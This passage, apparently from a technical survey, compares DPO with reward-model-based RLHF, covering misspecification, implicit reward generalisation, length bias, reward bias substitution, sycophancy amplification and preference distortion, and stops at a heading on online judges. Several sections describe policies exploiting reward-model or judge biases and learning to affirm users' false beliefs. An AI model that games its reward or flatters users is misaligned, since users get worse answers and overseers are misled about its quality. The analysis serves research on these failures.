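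Song and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic, because it is more natural for the reference policy to write both answers in a pair. In that case, only the average log-probability over chosen and rejected answers together has to fall. If that average falls by 2 nats and the gap between them grows by 3, the chosen answers fall by 0.5 nats and the rejected ones by 3.5. If the gap grew by 5 nats instead, the chosen answers would rise by 0.5. The log-probability of chosen answers therefore commonly falls, but it doesn't have to.

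A fall in the probability of preferred answers can also be useful if the best answer isn't in the data. Song and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial answers, each described by 16 features that determined its true reward. The preference pairs covered 50 of the answers and left out the best one. During training, both DPO and reinforcement learning made the preferred answers in the data less likely and the unseen best answer more likely. Comparisons among the 50 carried information about the rest because all the answers were described by the same features.

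They then removed the shared features by using 500 independent answers, half of which appeared in the data. DPO now raised the average probability of the unseen answers, although nothing in the data showed whether they were good. This result must depend on some detail of the setup, because with a separate score for each answer, a uniform starting policy and plain gradient steps, the unseen answers would lose probability overall, as y3 did in the simple model above. The contrast with shared features still makes sense, though, since DPO can favour good unseen answers only if they share features with the good answers in the data.

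### How far the likelihood should fall

Shi and colleagues looked for the point where the fall becomes harmful. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss like SLiC's. They then used a separate reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with answers from other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The best policies usually fell in the middle of the range, not at the top, for both the probability they gave the chosen answers and the gap between chosen and rejected answers. With DPO and IPO, very large gaps went with lower win rates, especially after 1,000 training steps. Answer length didn't explain the pattern, as it had no significant correlation with the probability of the chosen answers.

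Shi and colleagues attribute the early benefit to diversity. Policies that gave the chosen answers less probability produced more varied text and at first did better on open-ended prompts, but they were worse at recalling facts. Accuracy on two question-answering benchmarks rose with the likelihood of the chosen answers. The best amount of displacement may therefore differ between a creative writing assistant and a model that mainly answers factual questions.

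Shi and colleagues also identify two warning signs, both based on the ten likeliest next tokens. With DPO and IPO, the entropy of these tokens, which measures how evenly the probability is spread among them, rises at first and then falls, often starting when the win rate peaks. They interpret the fall as a sign that other tokens have become likelier than those in the chosen answers. With the hinge loss, entropy keeps rising, but the ten tokens' combined probability shrinks, so the policy more often picks unlikely words and may switch languages mid-answer.

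Both signs are easy to track because they need no new labels, and Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training when entropy falls below a threshold. However, they measured quality with a reward model, so a policy that exploited that model's biases could look better than it was. They also excluded the least likely tokens when generating answers, which may have hidden some of the damage.

A common alternative is to add a language-modelling loss on the chosen answers, as Meta did for Llama 3.1. Shi and colleagues tested four strengths of this loss with DPO. It had little effect on the win rate when it left the chosen answers' likelihood unchanged. When it raised that likelihood, it could raise it too far and make the policy worse.

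## What happens when the model cannot represent the true reward

DPO can also go wrong even with unlimited comparisons between every pair of answers. Its derivation substitutes the policy being trained for the optimal policy, which is valid only if some setting of the network's parameters produces the optimal policy. This condition often isn't met, because a language model has far too few parameters to set the probability of every possible text independently. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters can represent the true reward or the best policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can then make a policy worse than it was before training.

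### Three answers and one parameter

Their example has one prompt and three answers, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter t, and its probabilities for the three answers are proportional to

e^t, e^−t, 1

Before training, t is zero, so each answer has a probability of one third and the expected reward is 2. Raising t makes the second answer, the best one, less likely. A good training method should therefore lower t.

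The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and are unlimited in number, but nearly all of them compare answers 1 and 3. Annotators choose answer 1 in 73% of these comparisons because its reward is 1 higher. In DPO, the implicit reward of answer 1 exceeds that of answer 3 by beta × t, so the loss is lowest when t is close to 1/beta. The table shows the results for beta = 2.

| Policy | t | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Expected reward |
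|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.88 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | −0.21 | 27% | 41% | 33% | 2.08 |
| Two-stage method | −0.33 | 23% | 45% | 32% | 2.13 |

The two-stage method does better because its reward model can score each answer separately. The reward model needs only some comparisons involving answer 2 to learn that this answer is the best, and reinforcement learning then adjusts t to suit those scores. DPO has to fit the labels by changing t, and it can fit the preference for answer 1 over answer 3 only by raising t, which also lowers the probability of answer 2.

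As t rises from 0 to 0.5, the preference loss and the true reward both fall steadily. This is over-optimisation in the strict sense, without a reward model or overfitting, although the example lacks the early improvement found in the Pythia experiments. Noisy labels and too little data can't explain the failure, and DPO reaches the exact minimum of its loss. Poor coverage can't explain it either, because the reference policy gives every answer a probability of one third.

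The failure depends on a lopsided dataset. DPO moves t in the wrong direction only when more than about 65% of all comparisons are between answers 1 and 3, assuming the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs. If pairs were sampled from the untrained policy, each comparison would appear equally often, and DPO would improve the policy, though by less than the two-stage method would.

### DPO as a projection

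The general result behind the example describes DPO as a projection. With unlimited data, DPO chooses, from all the implicit rewards that the policy can express, the one that minimises the sum over pairs of

number of comparisons × KL divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities

The rewards a model can express can be pictured as a surface in the much larger space of all possible rewards. If the true reward lies on the surface, DPO finds it regardless of the comparison counts, because every KL divergence is zero there. Otherwise, DPO finds the closest point on the surface, and the comparison counts determine which point that is. A developer who collects twice as many labels for one kind of answer may therefore get a different policy, even if every label is sampled from people's true preferences.

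It is unclear how much this matters for a large language model. A network with billions of parameters may be able to fit every pair in a dataset of tens of thousands of preference pairs, however the pairs are weighted. The projection result concerns the whole distribution of possible comparisons, which no dataset contains. Gopalan and colleagues also rely on an approximation that is accurate when beta is large and the policy stays near the reference policy, but developers often use a beta of around 0.1.

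### AuxDPO

Their proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of every answer in the training data. The corrections account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, and the finished policy doesn't use them. If they were unrestricted, they could explain all the labels by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore permits only corrections that wouldn't change the policy chosen by the two-stage method, at least close to the reference policy. For each parameter, the average under the reference policy of

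correction × rate of change of the answer's log probability

must be zero.

In the example, the rates of change at t = 0 are 1, −1 and 0, so answers 1 and 2 must have the same correction, while answer 3 can have any. Equal corrections cancel when answers 1 and 2 are compared, so t must account for people's preference for answer 2. The gap between the two answers' implicit rewards is 2 × beta × t and the true gap is −1, so t is −0.25 when beta is 2. The expected reward is then 2.09, whatever the mix of comparisons. The two-stage optimum is t = −0.33, and the difference between the two values of t shrinks as beta grows.

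On real datasets, AuxDPO replaces the exact restriction with a penalty. A dataset has far fewer answers than the network has parameters, so the exact restriction would impose many more equations than there are corrections to solve for, and would probably force every correction to zero. AuxDPO may therefore work partly because the penalty allows corrections that the exact restriction would rule out, in which case the theory doesn't fully explain its results.

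Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. Before this training, the model answered 25.4% correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1%, IPO to 31.7%, DPO-Positive to 32.6% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. On the history questions, DPO lowered the score from 38.1% to 32.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 47.4%. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro, DPO scored 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%, a smaller gap than with UltraFeedback.

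AuxDPO was also better than DPO at ranking correct or chosen answers above the alternatives in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. But the main comparisons don't include a two-stage run, so we can't tell from them whether AuxDPO closes the gap that motivated it. Exam scores are also a poor measure of the quality of open-ended answers.

### A claimed condition for equivalence

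Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a different explanation of when the two methods part ways. They argue that DPO's derivation assumes that the optimal policy makes the preferred answer in every pair more likely than the rejected one. The KL penalty can prevent this if the reference policy strongly favours the rejected answer. They claim that the methods have equivalent objectives if and only if every pair satisfies

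log(reference probability of preferred / reference probability of rejected) > −(reward gap) / beta

A case with two answers shows that the condition isn't necessary. The reference policy gives the preferred answer 10% and the rejected one 90%, and the reward gap and beta are both 1. The left side is −2.2 and the right side is −1, so the pair violates the condition. The two-stage optimum multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e, which raises its probability to 23%. A reward gap of 1 means that 73% of labels favour the preferred answer, so the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1, which also multiplies the odds by e. Both methods therefore produce the same policy, which still favours the rejected answer.

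The cancellation in DPO's derivation is an identity between rewards and log-ratios, and it holds whichever answer the optimal policy ranks first. Yang and colleagues state this identity themselves. Their condition is also not sufficient when the policy class is limited. In the three-answer example, the reference policy is uniform, so every pair satisfies the condition, but DPO and the two-stage method move t in opposite directions.

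They also argue that DPO can become trapped before it reverses a bad ranking, because its gradient is weak when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected answer. However, every pair starts training with a weight of 0.5, regardless of the reference policy, and the weight falls only as the margin grows. In the two-answer case, it would drop to 0.1 by the time the answers were equally likely, which would slow training but not stop it. With beta at 0.1, the weight would still be 0.45 at that point.

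Yang and colleagues are right that lowering the DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the policy prefers the better answer. This limitation comes from the KL-penalised objective, which DPO shares with the two-stage method. Their alternative, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), changes the objective by rewarding the policy for ranking preferred answers first. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, its win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 32.6%, against 28.9% for DPO, and the 90% confidence intervals don't overlap. On AlpacaEval 2 the length-controlled win rates were closer, at 26.6% and 25.1%. These results support CPO as a training method, but they aren't a test of the equivalence claim.

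### Which of the two models falls short

In the three-answer example, only the policy was limited, and the reward model could represent the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) covers all four cases, in which the policy, the reward model, both or neither are limited. It assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, and measures each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

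| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO reaches it, and the two-stage method can do worse |
| **Policy cannot** | The two-stage method finds the best available policy, and DPO can do worse | Either method can do better |

When the policy is inadequate but the reward model is not, the two-stage method is at least as good as DPO, because it learns the right reward and then makes the best use of the limited policy. Shi and colleagues give an example in which DPO remains worse even when it trains on new answers sampled in a way designed to bring it closer to the two-stage objective.

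Suppose that, in the three-answer example, only the reward model is inadequate. The policy can set all three probabilities freely, but the reward model can only give scores of the form s, −s and 0. Trained on labels that nearly all compare answers 1 and 3, the reward model settles near s = 1 and ranks the best answer last. With beta at 2, the optimal policy for those scores is the same poor policy as before, with an expected true reward of 1.88. DPO can now fit every comparison exactly, and its policy gives the best answer 51% of the time, for an expected true reward of 2.32.

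This is the strongest theoretical argument for removing the reward model. The two-stage policy exploits a scoring error that more data would not correct, and DPO avoids that error because it has no separate reward model. The situation is realistic in one respect, since developers often use a reward model smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2022 work on following instructions, which paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

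But the argument requires a policy that can represent the optimum, which is usually harder than representing the reward. A reward model gives one score to a finished answer. A language model writes one token at a time, so its probabilities for the first token must already reflect where each opening tends to lead. Suppose an answer earns 1 point if its conclusion is correct and nothing otherwise, so that the reward model only has to check the conclusion. Suppose also that beta is 0.1, and that the reference policy reaches a correct conclusion half the time after one opening and a tenth of the time after another. The optimal policy then has to make the first opening about five times as likely, relative to the second, as it is under the reference policy.

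Shi and colleagues expect a policy to be misspecified more often than a reward model of the same size. This weakens the case for DPO when the two networks are equally large, but not when the reward model is much smaller or poorly trained.

If neither the reward model nor the policy's implicit reward can represent the true reward, the result depends on which errors each one makes. When the two can express exactly the same functions, training with a reward model and training without one give policies of equal quality. Shi and colleagues construct cases where the two differ in what they can express, and each method gives the better policy in some of them. This holds even when one class of functions contains the other, so a more expressive reward model can still lead to a worse policy.

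They tested these predictions on safety questions with GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, using another trained model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The two-stage method did better than DPO with the weak policy and an exact reward model. DPO did better with the full policy and a weak reward model, and also when both were weakened. They attribute this last result to an especially poor reward model.

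These runs used an online version of DPO that trains on newly generated answers, so they don't directly test DPO on a fixed dataset. They show that the predicted reversals can happen in a real network when it is deliberately restricted, but not which restriction matters in ordinary training.

Shi and colleagues also cite the original DPO experiments as a case where DPO beat PPO because PPO's reward model was weak. In the film-review task, however, DPO beat even the PPO run that used the true reward.

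### How much data each method needs

When data is limited, a reward model and a policy can also differ because the reward may be simple in a way that only the reward model can use. Shi and colleagues study two-token answers whose reward depends on only k of the first token's d features and on a known feature of the pair. A reward model can learn which k features matter. A policy must also account for the second tokens that are likely to follow, which can make all d features relevant to its choice of the first token.

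If n is the number of labelled pairs, the mean squared errors of the learned rewards are roughly proportional to

reward model: k × log(d) / n

DPO: d / n

With 1,000 features, 10 of which matter, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. The advantage depends on how sparse human preferences are. Shi and colleagues cite a report that a good reward model can be built on 4.2% to 7.5% of a network's features. At 5%, or 50 of 1,000 features, the error is only about 3 times smaller.

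Fitting the reward model in this comparison requires searching for the best small set of features, which is generally impractical when there are many. For a computationally efficient method, Shi and colleagues prove only an error proportional to the square root of k × log(d) / n. Their lower bound on DPO's error applies when n is at least of the order of d², and in that range the efficient method's guarantee is no better than d / n. With 1,000 features (d), 10 of them relevant (k), and a million pairs (n), it is about eight times worse. The theorem therefore establishes an advantage only for a reward model fitted with the impractical search.

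Their experiment gives more practical support. They trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs, both as an ordinary reward model and with DPO, and compared how well the two learned the reward. The ordinary reward model did better than DPO as the data became scarcer, for both safety and overall quality labels.

### Implicit rewards and unfamiliar wording

Larger models show a similar gap. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of reward models from six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Both reward models in each pair started from the same language model and used the same data and loss. The explicit one computed its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, and the implicit one used DPO's log-ratio. They measured how often each ranked the chosen answer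 above the rejected one.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
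| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Differently worded mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did worse than explicit reward models when the wording changed, and in one case their accuracy fell almost to chance. But they did better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, so the common claim that implicit rewards generalise worse is too broad. After training on mathematics, neither type did much better than chance on chat and code.

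Razin and colleagues trace the problem to how each update affects the rewards for other answers. Suppose a model learns to prefer "Yes" to "No" and must then compare "Sure" with "Nope". If the internal representations of "Yes" and "Sure" are similar, raising an explicit reward for "Yes" also raises it for "Sure". But the implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. In a simplified model with fixed internal representations and one-token answers, training on "Yes" and "No" changes the log probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" by the same amount, so the model never learns which of them is better. They prove that its accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%.

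In longer answers, words that could fill the same place in a sentence compete for probability, so making one wording more likely may reduce the implicit reward of another with the same meaning. In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. The models with implicit rewards had learned to favour the particular agreeing sentences used in training, and usually ranked other expressions of agreement below disagreement.

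The test is extreme because it uses only eight replies, but it shows a concrete way that DPO can raise the probability of some wordings without learning the quality that people liked in them. It is less certain how much this harms the answers that a DPO policy writes, because Razin and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, which didn't predict win rates in the Pythia experiments.

### Judging and generating

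Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, find that methods that first train a reward model usually do better in published comparisons than methods that train the policy directly on preference labels. This is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels used to train it, and sampling answers from the policy adds none. Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two approaches are equivalent under idealised assumptions.

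*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* explains this by noting that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A simple reward may be enough to recognise a good summary, even if the policy that writes good summaries is complicated. The two-stage method learns the simple reward from the labels, and reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO has to search among all policies. The version of the paper published in 2026 adds that the smaller search requires less data. This explanation agrees with the sparse-reward result, in which a simple reward had a complicated matching policy.

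Swamy and colleagues tested rival explanations by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They optimised the policy with the DPO loss in both the online and offline runs, so that a difference between algorithms couldn't account for the results. They report evidence against three alternatives: that online training merely keeps the policy closer to the reference, that sampling from the policy just makes optimisation easier, and that reward models benefit from a wider range of data. They don't claim to have ruled these out completely.

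Razin and colleagues show that a DPO policy can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, so the same explanation does not account for the poor accuracy of implicit rewards. With beta at 0.1, a policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of 1 without making correct answers more than about 22,000 times as likely as before. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy can rank every answer correctly and still produce a correct one only about once in 45 million attempts.

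They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are generally much harder to find than to check. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters used its implicit reward to pick the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more than the 98.0% for an explicit reward model. But when asked to write routes, it produced no valid ones. A separate reward model wouldn't necessarily have helped, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce valid routes if the policy sometimes writes them.

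## Biases in the preference labels

Label bias can make answers worse even when a method has plenty of data and fits the labels exactly. More labels from the same annotators don't help, and a closer fit can do more harm. Yang and colleagues warn that following the preference data more strictly may amplify its biases, a concern they raise about their own method, CPO, as well as DPO, IPO and RLHF.

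### Length in the labels and in the answers

Length bias is easy to measure. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) compared answer lengths in two public datasets. Chosen answers were on average 5% longer than rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogue data and 8% longer in the Reddit summaries (37.9 tokens against 35.2). The researchers used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on each dataset. The models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and grew longer as beta got smaller.

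A slight taste for length can have this effect even if the policy fits the labels perfectly. Suppose that the reference policy's answer lengths follow a bell curve, that both answers in each pair come from this policy and differ little in other ways, and that annotators' reward rises slightly with length. The best policy under the KL penalty then lengthens the average answer by roughly

(average chosen length − average rejected length) / beta

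For the Reddit summaries with beta at 0.1, this comes to 27 extra tokens, which would take the average from about 37 to 64.

Park and colleagues give a different explanation. They found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers in the dataset, but that length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in that reward on the policy's own answers. They conclude that DPO extrapolates a bias towards length to answers unlike those in the dataset, much as a separate reward model can.

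This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because an implicit reward is a sum over tokens. On text the policy generated, each token adds a positive amount on average, since the policy assigns that text more probability than the reference policy does. If a new style adds 0.01 per token, a 200-token answer scores 1 point more than a 100-token answer, even if the policy does not favour longer answers. The doubling in length is real, but it could come from the labels, extrapolation or both. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is itself sensitive to length, which would be a third possible cause. Its modified version of DPO shortened answers by 10% to 40%.

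*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* repeats the regression of implicit reward on length for several model sizes and checkpoints. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and at every size it explained more when the KL budget was tight. The researchers suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest features that predict the labels. Accumulation over tokens might explain some of the size effect, since the smallest model moved furthest from the reference policy. It is less likely to explain the effect of the KL budget, because a policy that stays close to the reference accumulates less per token.

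### Correcting for length

To counter the bias, Park and colleagues subtracted a penalty of alpha per token from the reward in the KL-penalised objective and repeated DPO's derivation. This gives the usual DPO loss with one extra term in the margin:

alpha × (length of chosen answer − length of rejected answer)

When alpha is 0.01, a pair whose chosen answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one starts training with a margin of 0.5 instead of zero. Length already accounts for part of the label, so the pair's initial training weight falls from 0.5 to 0.38. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62.

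The correction kept answers much closer to their original length. At the same beta, win rates rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. At the same average length, corrected policies had win rates nearly 20% better on dialogue and nearly 15% better on summaries. However, the ordinary DPO policies in that comparison were trained with a larger beta, so part of this gain may come from the corrected policies' looser KL constraint.

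Park and colleagues also followed two dialogue runs through two passes over the data. In the first tenth of a pass, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers and reached its best win rate. After that, only length and KL divergence kept rising. The corrected run improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. The judge was GPT-4, which is known to favour long answers. Park and colleagues therefore suspect that ordinary DPO gained its early wins by exploiting this bias and then failed to learn subtler qualities.

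Length doesn't explain the whole decline, though. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, adding the same correction to a 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the curve of win rate against KL divergence, but quality still fell after the peak. The researchers say the correction may even have made over-optimisation worse.

### Reward bias substitution

A policy that can no longer raise its reward through length may do so through another bias instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and define it by what happens to the optimised policy after developers correct one bias. The table shows the possible outcomes.

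| True reward | Other unwanted traits don't change | Another unwanted trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They demonstrated harmful substitution by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

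| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer gets higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a multiple-choice test alone would have missed the damage. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their original levels, which shows that the penalty caused the change. It is less certain that confidence rose because it was rewarded, since shorter answers may simply leave less room for caveats and reasoning.

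A simple model in the paper shows how substitution could work. Suppose longer answers tend to hedge more, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5 under the reference policy. The proxy adds 0.2 for each standard deviation of length and 0.1 for each standard deviation of confidence, and beta is 0.1. The reward for confidence then raises average confidence by one standard deviation, but the reward for length lowers it by the same amount through the correlation, leaving it unchanged. If a developer removes the reward for length, the policy becomes one standard deviation more confident because nothing offsets the existing bias towards confidence.

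Tests on a fixed set of answers can't detect this. In the example, the correction removes the proxy's dependence on length and leaves its dependence on confidence unchanged, as intended. But the outcome depends on how the two traits are related in the reference policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on fixed test answers can reliably separate successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the test includes the true reward. One has to measure the true reward and the other traits on the optimised policies' answers.

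They also tested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all answers, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, this preference was stronger than their original preference for longer or shorter answers. Optimisation selects among answers to the same prompt, so the second result matters more. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution.

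They extend the argument to DPO by treating its implicit reward as the proxy. The DPO policy is always optimal for this reward. If a developer corrects the implicit reward after training and then optimises a new policy for it, the earlier results still hold, provided that the probability ratios between the policy and the reference policy stay within limits.

Most length corrections for DPO instead change the loss and train a new policy. At the ideal optimum, Park and colleagues' version is equivalent to subtracting a fixed length penalty from the reward, as in the GRPO experiment. Lamparth and colleagues therefore expect fixed tests to miss substitution in length-corrected DPO too, but they give no separate proof, and training may not reach the ideal optimum. They demonstrated substitution in a policy trained with reinforcement learning, so in DPO it remains a theoretical prediction.

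### Agreement and persuasive errors

Length is linked to sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what the user believes even when it is wrong. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter, so penalising length could encourage sycophancy. In the GRPO runs, though, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

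The labels themselves can also teach sycophancy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data in which annotators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation amplifies such a preference. If p is the probability that the reference policy agrees with a false belief, then optimisation changes it by

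p × (1 − p) × (average weight of agreeing answers − average weight of correcting answers) / Z

The weight of an answer is exp(reward/beta), and Z is the average weight of all answers under the reference policy. Suppose annotators prefer agreement to correction 55% of the time, which is a reward gap of 0.2, and the reference policy agrees 30% of the time. With beta at 0.1, the optimal policy agrees 76% of the time. If the reference policy agrees only once in 1,000 answers, the same bias raises this to about 7 in 1,000, so sycophancy grows most where the reference policy is unsure.

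An average preference for honest correction is not enough to prevent sycophancy. When the KL penalty is strong, optimisation favours whichever kind of answer, correcting or agreeing, has the higher average reward. When the penalty is weak, a few very high scores can reverse that effect. Suppose every correction scores 0, while the scores of agreeing answers are Gaussian with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 0.2. Optimisation then reduces agreement when the KL coefficient, beta, is above 0.2 and increases it when beta is below 0.2.

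Persuasive errors arise similarly when annotators can't check an answer. Suppose they compare a confident wrong answer with a hesitant correct one. They choose the correct answer whenever they spot the error, and otherwise choose the confident one 70% of the time. The labels then favour the wrong answer if annotators spot fewer than 29% of the errors. Neither reward modelling nor DPO can detect the majority's mistake from these labels.

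It is unclear which method trains these faults into a model more strongly. Shapira and colleagues note that earlier evidence on sycophancy often doesn't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the optimisation algorithm. A comparison would have to train one model with each method, using the same labels and starting model, then count how often each trained model endorses false beliefs or defends wrong answers. No published study appears to have done this for sycophancy, and neither Shapira and colleagues nor Lamparth and colleagues do it for persuasive errors. The two methods share an optimum in theory, so the same biased labels should affect both, but in practice the methods may amplify the bias by different amounts.

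### When annotators want different things

Training can also fail people even when every annotator answers honestly, because annotators may want different things. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss in average satisfaction. In their model, each person values each answer between 0 and 1 and compares answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. This multiplies the difference in value by a constant k, which sets how consistently people choose the answer they value more. When k is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time.

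Distortion is the highest average satisfaction any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average satisfaction the trained policy achieves. A distortion of 4 means the trained policy achieves a quarter of the average satisfaction that was possible. The table gives approximate worst cases for large k and unlimited comparisons.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, if each person makes one comparison | At least k/2 | At least k/2 |
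| RLHF and DPO | At least k, at most of order k² | Grows at least exponentially with k |
| Nash learning from human feedback | k/2 | k/2 |

Some loss is unavoidable because people's choices reveal little about how much they care. With k at 5, someone with a gap of 0.5 chooses the preferred answer 92% of the time. Doubling the gap raises this by only 7 percentage points, so that person has barely more influence than someone with half as much at stake.

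A KL limit can make the problem much worse. Suppose that k is 5 and there are three possible answers, A, B and C. Most people (97%) value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1. The remaining 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. B beats C in 3.6% of comparisons and A beats C in 3.2%, because the minority's strong preference for B outweighs the majority's mild preference for A. If annotators compare A and B with C 200 times as often as with each other, the fitted reward ranks B above A, even though A wins 71% of their direct comparisons.

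This wouldn't matter if the policy could choose C. But suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often and never writes C, and the KL limit is 0.69 nats. The policy can then choose any mix of A and B, but not C. RLHF makes it always choose B, which gives an average satisfaction of 0.03, when A would have given 0.19. Gölz and colleagues show that the possible loss has no limit, even for a fixed k, if developers choose the two answers in each pair in a correlated way.

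This analysis assumes a policy that can represent any distribution, which makes DPO equivalent to RLHF, so DPO has the same distortion. Omitting the reward model therefore doesn't help if the method still fits one Bradley–Terry reward to everyone's preferences. Nash learning looks for a policy whose responses are preferred at least as often as those of any other policy within the KL limit, and its guarantee holds regardless of how developers choose the pairs.

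These are worst cases, so they don't show how much satisfaction ordinary preference training loses. The exponential result also relies on comparisons between answers that differ greatly from the reference policy's own. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the loss can be when the two match.

### Inspecting and correcting a reward model

A separate reward model lets developers look for biases before they train the policy. They can score two answers that differ only in length, or a correction and a flattering reply to the same false claim. They can then adjust the scores without collecting new labels. Shapira and colleagues, for example, derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level. Their penalty targets a single trait, so the policy could still learn to exploit a different bias.

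With DPO, developers can inspect the final implicit reward only after training. But before training, they can examine the labels for biases, as Park and colleagues did for length, and adjust the loss. They could also train a reward model on the same pairs only to look for biases, although the DPO policy might generalise differently from that model.

A reward model is more useful for finding a bias than for showing that a correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with those of PPO. Accuracy was informative, but reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

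Developers can partly close this gap by running best-of-n sampling with the corrected reward model and checking the selected answers for length, confidence, sycophancy and factual errors. An advantage of having a separate reward model is that they can see which kinds of answer it scores highly before training a policy. With DPO, the equivalent check requires a training run for each correction, but the developer then sees the trained policy's own answers.

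## Preference methods that train on the model's own answers

Ordinary DPO is an offline method because its preference pairs are fixed before training starts. In online DPO, the current policy writes two answers to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the usual DPO loss on that pair updates the policy. The updated policy then writes the next pair. Iterative DPO works the same way, but trains on many new pairs before the policy writes more.

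Sampling new answers from the policy during training helps the comparisons cover what it has started to write. Offline DPO can raise the probability of an answer that appears in none of its comparisons. In the online loop, an answer that reaches 1% of the policy's output appears in about 2% of new pairs, or two or three pairs in a batch of 128. If the answer is bad and the judge ranks it below the other answer in the pair, the loss pushes its probability back down.

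### The judge as a proxy

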